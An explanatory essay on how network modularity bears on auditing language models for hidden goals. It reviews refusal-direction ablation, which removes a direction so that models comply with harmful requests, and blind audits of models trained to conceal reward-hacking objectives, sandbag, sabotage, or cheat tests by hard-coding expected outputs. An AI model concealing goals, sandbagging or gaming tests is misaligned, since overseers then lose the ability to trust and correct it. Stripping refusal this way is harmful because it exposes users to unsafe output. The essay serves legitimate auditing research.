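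A layer boundary is easy to find, but everything that later layers use has to cross it. An interval summary of a residual stream with 4,096 numbers needs only 8,192 bounds, but it omits every relation between the numbers. There are about 8.4 million pairs, and a relation can involve many more than two numbers. A verifier that works layer by layer must therefore either discard relations, as interval propagation does, or keep a description that may be too large to compute with.

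The short proofs for the number task divide the model differently, separating the choice of which number to attend to from the copying of that number, though both happen in the same layer. The researchers could use this division only because they had already worked out what the model does.

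## What modularity would change in auditing learned goals

An alignment audit is a systematic search for goals or tendencies that a model's developers didn't intend, including ones the model conceals. Auditors usually don't know in advance how the model works. If the model has separable parts, the audit takes less work and can support stronger conclusions.

### The cost of checking 10,000 parts

Suppose researchers have divided a network into 10,000 parts, and each part takes input from five others through declared connections. An auditor checks every part once and every connection once, which makes 10,000 + 50,000 = 60,000 checks. If any two parts may interact, whether or not anyone has declared a connection, the auditor also has to check every pair:

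$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999}{2} = 49{,}995{,}000$$

If any set of parts may have a joint effect that its smaller subsets don't have, there are 2<sup>10,000</sup> sets to check.

| What may interact | Checks | At one minute per check |
|---|---|---|
| Declared connections only | 60,000 | half a working year |
| Any two parts | 50 million more | about 420 working years |
| Any three parts | 167 billion more | about 1.4 million working years |
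| Any set of parts | about 10<sup>3010</sup> | impossible |

Software could run 50 million checks, but no computer could run 10<sup>3010</sup>. Checking only the declared connections also saves more work as the number of parts grows. For a million parts, it would take 6 million checks, while checking every pair would take 500 billion.

The figure of 60,000 holds only if the list of connections is complete and each check covers every input a part could receive. The figure for pairs holds only if checking pairs reveals everything that larger groups do. This is false for GPT-2 small, whose backup heads matter most when three other heads are all missing. Checking every set requires no assumptions about the network, which is why it is infeasible.

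Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition has almost exactly this many parts. The model needs only about 2% of them for a typical token, so on ordinary text it behaves somewhat like a model with few connections. But they also found damaging combinations, so the last row of the table still applies to the auditor in the worst case. Gao and colleagues' sparse networks come closest to the first row, though only at small sizes.

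An auditor who could prove a tight enough bound on how parts affect each other would not have to test every combination. Suppose the auditor proves that each of the other 9,999 parts shifts a given part's output by at most 0.0001, and that joint effects never exceed the sum of the separate ones. Then all of them together shift it by less than 1. If the limit were 0.01 per part, the total could be almost 100, which might be far larger than the output itself. Nobody has yet proved useful bounds of this kind for a whole language model.

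### Finding one goal and ruling out others

One localised finding can support an auditor's claim that a model has a particular goal, such as pleasing the people who grade it. If switching off a small part of the network stops the grader-pleasing behaviour in many situations, and switching that part on causes the behaviour where it was absent, the auditor has good evidence without understanding the rest of the network. Similarly, bug finders that use incorrectness logic can ignore most paths through a program and still prove that an error is real.

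Showing that the model has no other goal is much harder. The auditor needs a complete list of the parts that could contribute to a goal, and a bound on what those parts can do together. A list that covers 99% of 10,000 parts leaves 100 unexamined. A description that reproduces the model's behaviour on 99.9% of prompts could still omit something the model does on one prompt in 10,000.

Testing behaviour alone has a similar limit. If 3,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no sign of a goal, the auditor can be 95% confident that the goal appears in fewer than about one in 1,000 conversations of that kind. This doesn't rule out a goal that appears only after a rare trigger, or one that the model hides whenever it detects a test.

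### A goal that no single part contains

Even with separable parts and complete contracts, an auditor could check every part and find no goal. Suppose such a system has three parts. One writes several draft replies, another predicts the score a grader would give each draft, and the last outputs the draft with the highest number. Each part passes its own check, but together they tend to produce whatever pleases graders, including flattery. If the developers replaced the score predictor with a part that estimates accuracy and left the other two unchanged, the system would select for accuracy instead.

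Modularity still helps here, because the auditor can work out the system's tendency from the three contracts without studying the parts again. But a contract can be true and still leave out what the auditor needs, as "The chooser returns one of the drafts" does. Program analysts know what to keep in a summary because they first choose the property to check, such as where a visitor's text can go. Goals have no agreed written specification to guide an auditor in the same way.

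A real language model has produced a similar result. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the networks that score replies during training, and to conceal this objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy for other researchers in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The copy has 52 separate habits that all serve the hidden objective of getting high scores.

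Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make models report such habits. They trained hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known planted behaviour. Then they trained a single small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that made each version describe its own behaviour. With the adapter attached, the copy reported 16 of the 52 habits, compared with only 2 without it. But it never stated that it was trying to get high scores. This shows that an auditor can find many of the habits and still miss the goal. It doesn't show how the network stores that goal, because the omission may be a limit of the adapter, which was trained to report one behaviour per model.

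### The refusal direction

Refusing harmful requests is a disposition rather than a full goal, but it is a good test of whether localised findings last, because several groups have rechecked the original claim. That claim comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi and colleagues. They averaged a model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference:

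$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They then removed this direction from the residual stream at every layer and token:

$$x \leftarrow x - (x \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions now complied with many of them. Adding r made the models refuse harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues concluded that this one direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

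Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other directions by gradient descent and found many. Some formed cones, sets of directions that still control refusal when mixed in any positive proportions. The original direction also affected more than refusal. Removing it from one small model, Gemma 2 2B, lowered the model's score on a test of truthfulness from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing a direction found by gradient descent lowered the score only to 51.4.

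Wollschläger and colleagues also found that perpendicular directions can interfere with each other. Removing one can change how strongly a later layer expresses the other, because the layers in between are non-linear. They therefore looked for directions that stay unaffected when the others are removed, and found several. An auditor who wants to treat two directions as separate parts has to test whether removing one affects the other, because perpendicular directions aren't always independent.

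The original tests covered only harmful requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete requests and of tasks that the model can't do. The directions for different kinds typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost perpendicular. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories.

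However, adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the models refused. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Joad and colleagues explain this by a shared core of features plus others specific to each kind of refusal. Adding directions without also removing them would have suggested a single mechanism.

A model may still represent a request as harmful after an attacker has suppressed its refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a study by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

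So the direction controls refusal, but the original finding was wrong that nothing else does. An auditor could use the finding to show that a model has a refusal mechanism, but not that removing the direction removes every such mechanism.

### Personas

Emergent misalignment is closer to a change of goals. If developers fine-tune a model (train it further) on a small, narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, it may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces this to features that represent misaligned characters. Strengthening one feature, for a "toxic persona", made models more misaligned, and suppressing it made them less so. Researchers could also use the feature to distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before tests of their answers showed a problem.

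Later research found other such features. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examined four openly available models. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Changing individual features could raise the rate of misaligned answers in a normal model to as much as 62%, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. If several features can each cause the behaviour, monitoring only the toxic persona might miss a model that becomes misaligned through another.

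Some evidence suggests that auditors could look in the same places in different models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites earlier findings that separately fine-tuned models converge on nearly the same direction. Its own experiments identify a small group of directions before any misalignment training. Knowing where to look could make a known kind of misalignment quicker to find, but it doesn't help with kinds nobody has seen yet.

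### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one group plants a goal or behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it. Researchers can measure success because the first group knows the answer. Four human teams audited Marks and colleagues' original model, and three found the hidden objective. Some did so by examining the features of a sparse autoencoder, though the teams also used other techniques.

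AI agents have since repeated that game. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. The agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to success. But the researchers developed the agent on the same game, so it may do worse on a new one.

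*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test with 56 models. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to confess it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
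|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing varied passages of plain text | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continuing replies from varied openings | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use another model to generate many prompts, and none examines the target's internals. Shenoy and colleagues later reached 59% on this benchmark with an adapter. They report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the adapter's lead is uncertain.

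Tools that read or alter the model's internals helped mainly on the easiest targets, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they did slightly worse than chat alone. In one favourable case, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, sparse autoencoder features raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 in 16 attempts. Generated openings led to 15 successes on the same model.

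Finding a relevant feature also didn't guarantee finding the behaviour. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder found a feature for the format of programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

### False alarms and lost evidence

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models. Two of its five models sandbagged, meaning they performed below their ability on some tests. The other three didn't, though any of the five could have odd habits meant to mislead the auditors.

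The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly, and wrongly accused all three harmless models of sandbagging. Classifiers that read the activations detected one of the sandbagging models, but they also responded to the odd habits. When the auditors could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct example restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved a harmless model too. With one team of auditors and so few models, Taylor and colleagues couldn't estimate error rates reliably.

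Auditing went better in an easier case, where the models had not been trained to hide their sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic. A human auditor working with an AI agent correctly distinguished these from two harmless models within two hours.

The agent alone identified only one of the three models. Its notes on individual transcripts, of which it had produced about 2,100, almost always flagged the sabotage. But its overall report on the other two models left those findings out, and the average scores obscured them because there were many milder problems. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the worst-scoring transcripts. A compositional audit depends on its summaries in the same way, because the next step can't use anything a summary leaves out.

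### Did the successful audits depend on modules?

None of these auditors divided a network into parts, checked each one and combined the results. Most successes came from behaviour, training data or what the model revealed about itself. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between the success of chat-only audits and how often a model mentioned its planted bias in its written reasoning.

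The interpretability tools may have benefited from a limited kind of separation, because planting one behaviour by fine-tuning can change a small, recognisable set of the model's representations, which the tools then detect. A goal that developed gradually throughout training might be spread across more of the model's representations.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters. They used seven training methods to give each of 61 small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Within each group, they adjusted the training so that the models showed the quirk about equally often. The success of four interpretability techniques still varied greatly from one model to the next. Quirks were often harder to find if the researchers had mixed them into the model's normal training data,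 and usually harder still if the model had learned them by imitating another model. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

These models have only about a billion parameters, and the quirks aren't goals that a model would have reason to protect. Even so, high scores on models with planted behaviours may partly reflect how those behaviours were planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool's benefits on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

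### Whether an audit survives further training

After a code change, an analyser such as Infer can keep the summaries of every procedure the change doesn't affect. Developers often continue to train a model after an audit. If the network had reliable interfaces, auditors could likewise keep their findings about the parts that the further training didn't affect.

Suppose further training changes 100 of the 10,000 parts. With five declared inputs each, the auditor has to recheck those 100 parts, their 500 inputs and the roughly 500 connections through which other parts read from them. That is about 1,100 checks instead of 60,000, as long as the changed parts still meet their old contracts. If any two parts may interact, the pairs that include a changed part number

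$$100 \times 9{,}900 + \frac{100 \times 99}{2} = 994{,}950$$

If training changes every part slightly, the auditor has to start again. Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust any weight, and nothing in the procedure keeps the effects of those changes within an interface.

Emergent misalignment shows that a narrow change in training can have broad effects. OpenAI's researchers found that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even data unrelated to safety, could undo the misalignment. Further training can therefore make an audit out of date, whether or not the audit found a problem. However, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that backdoors, which are planted behaviours that stay hidden until a secret trigger switches them on, can survive standard safety training.

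Researchers can use model diffing, which compares the model before and after training, instead of repeating the whole audit. One method is to average the difference in activations on unrelated text, amplify it, and add it to the new model's activations. The model may then write about whatever it was fine-tuned on. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), by Minder and colleagues, found that an AI agent with access to these differences identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. The method worked less well when the training data also contained unrelated material.

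*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' probabilities for each possible next token and looks for tokens to which the new model gives a higher probability. It succeeded in some harder cases where the earlier method failed, including ones where the bad examples were mixed with ordinary data. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) builds a shared list of features for both models. After narrow fine-tuning, usually only the highest-ranked feature caused the new behaviour.

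An apparent difference between the models can also come partly from how researchers train such a list of features. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data that reproduced a pattern attributed to differences between models. The pattern appeared when the list had 1,024 features for 700 true factors and disappeared when it had 4,096 features for 450.

Even a perfect comparison of the old and new models would cover only what changed. To conclude that the new model has no hidden goal, an auditor would need to know that the old model had none, that the change added none, and that the change doesn't activate something that was harmless in the old model. The last condition is hard to establish if emergent misalignment works by strengthening persona features that the model already had. An edit to one procedure in a program can also make an unchanged procedure unsafe, but the analyser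 can use the call graph to find which procedures to recheck.

Behaviours that predate the comparison are also harder to detect. When Shenoy and colleagues planted a behaviour after training their adapter, the model reported it in 22% to 26% of its answers. When the behaviour was already in the model used to train the adapter, the figure fell to 8% to 10%. An adapter can still save work, because auditors can reuse it on many descendants of one base model, but they cannot reuse one descendant's results for another.

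### What interpretability could certify

The most ambitious researchers hope to produce the complete inventory needed to show that a model lacks a particular goal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this hope to the "Circuits" programme of Olah and colleagues (2020), which described networks as interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. If researchers could list all the features and algorithms in a model, auditors could check the list for goals.

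Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, once shared that hope. Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, writes that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version "probably dead". In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda argues that models have too many messy details for researchers to understand enough of them to give robust guarantees. The incomplete decompositions of even small models support his view so far, but they don't rule out a better method.

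Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), arguing that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the field rests on a flawed assumption. They note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, whereas Google DeepMind has made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

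Nanda replies to such criticism that interpretability has already produced things useful for safety. The audits partly support him, since interpretability tools helped agents find the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' model. The claim that the field has provided no insight is therefore too strong. But methods that need no access to the network's internals did better on AuditBench, so it is reasonable to ask whether interpretability deserves as much effort as its supporters want.

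Nanda's own team argues for a middle course in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They recommend choosing a concrete safety problem, measuring progress on a test task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda gives the example of a Claude model that could tell when researchers were testing it. Adding a direction to its activations worked better than more complex methods.

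*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging research by whether it improves a chosen measure. Basic understanding may pay off in ways nobody can specify in advance, and a test task may reward methods that don't pay off. Szablewski and colleagues' results lend this objection some support, because a tool's score can depend heavily on how the test model was built. Without a test task, though, researchers have no early way to discover that their explanations are wrong.

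The pragmatic approach can help auditors find goals, but it doesn't aim to prove that a model has none. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability. An auditor who removes one harmful feature and then reports the model as safe might create that confidence, because the evidence supports only the claim that the feature was there and that removing it changed the behaviours tested.
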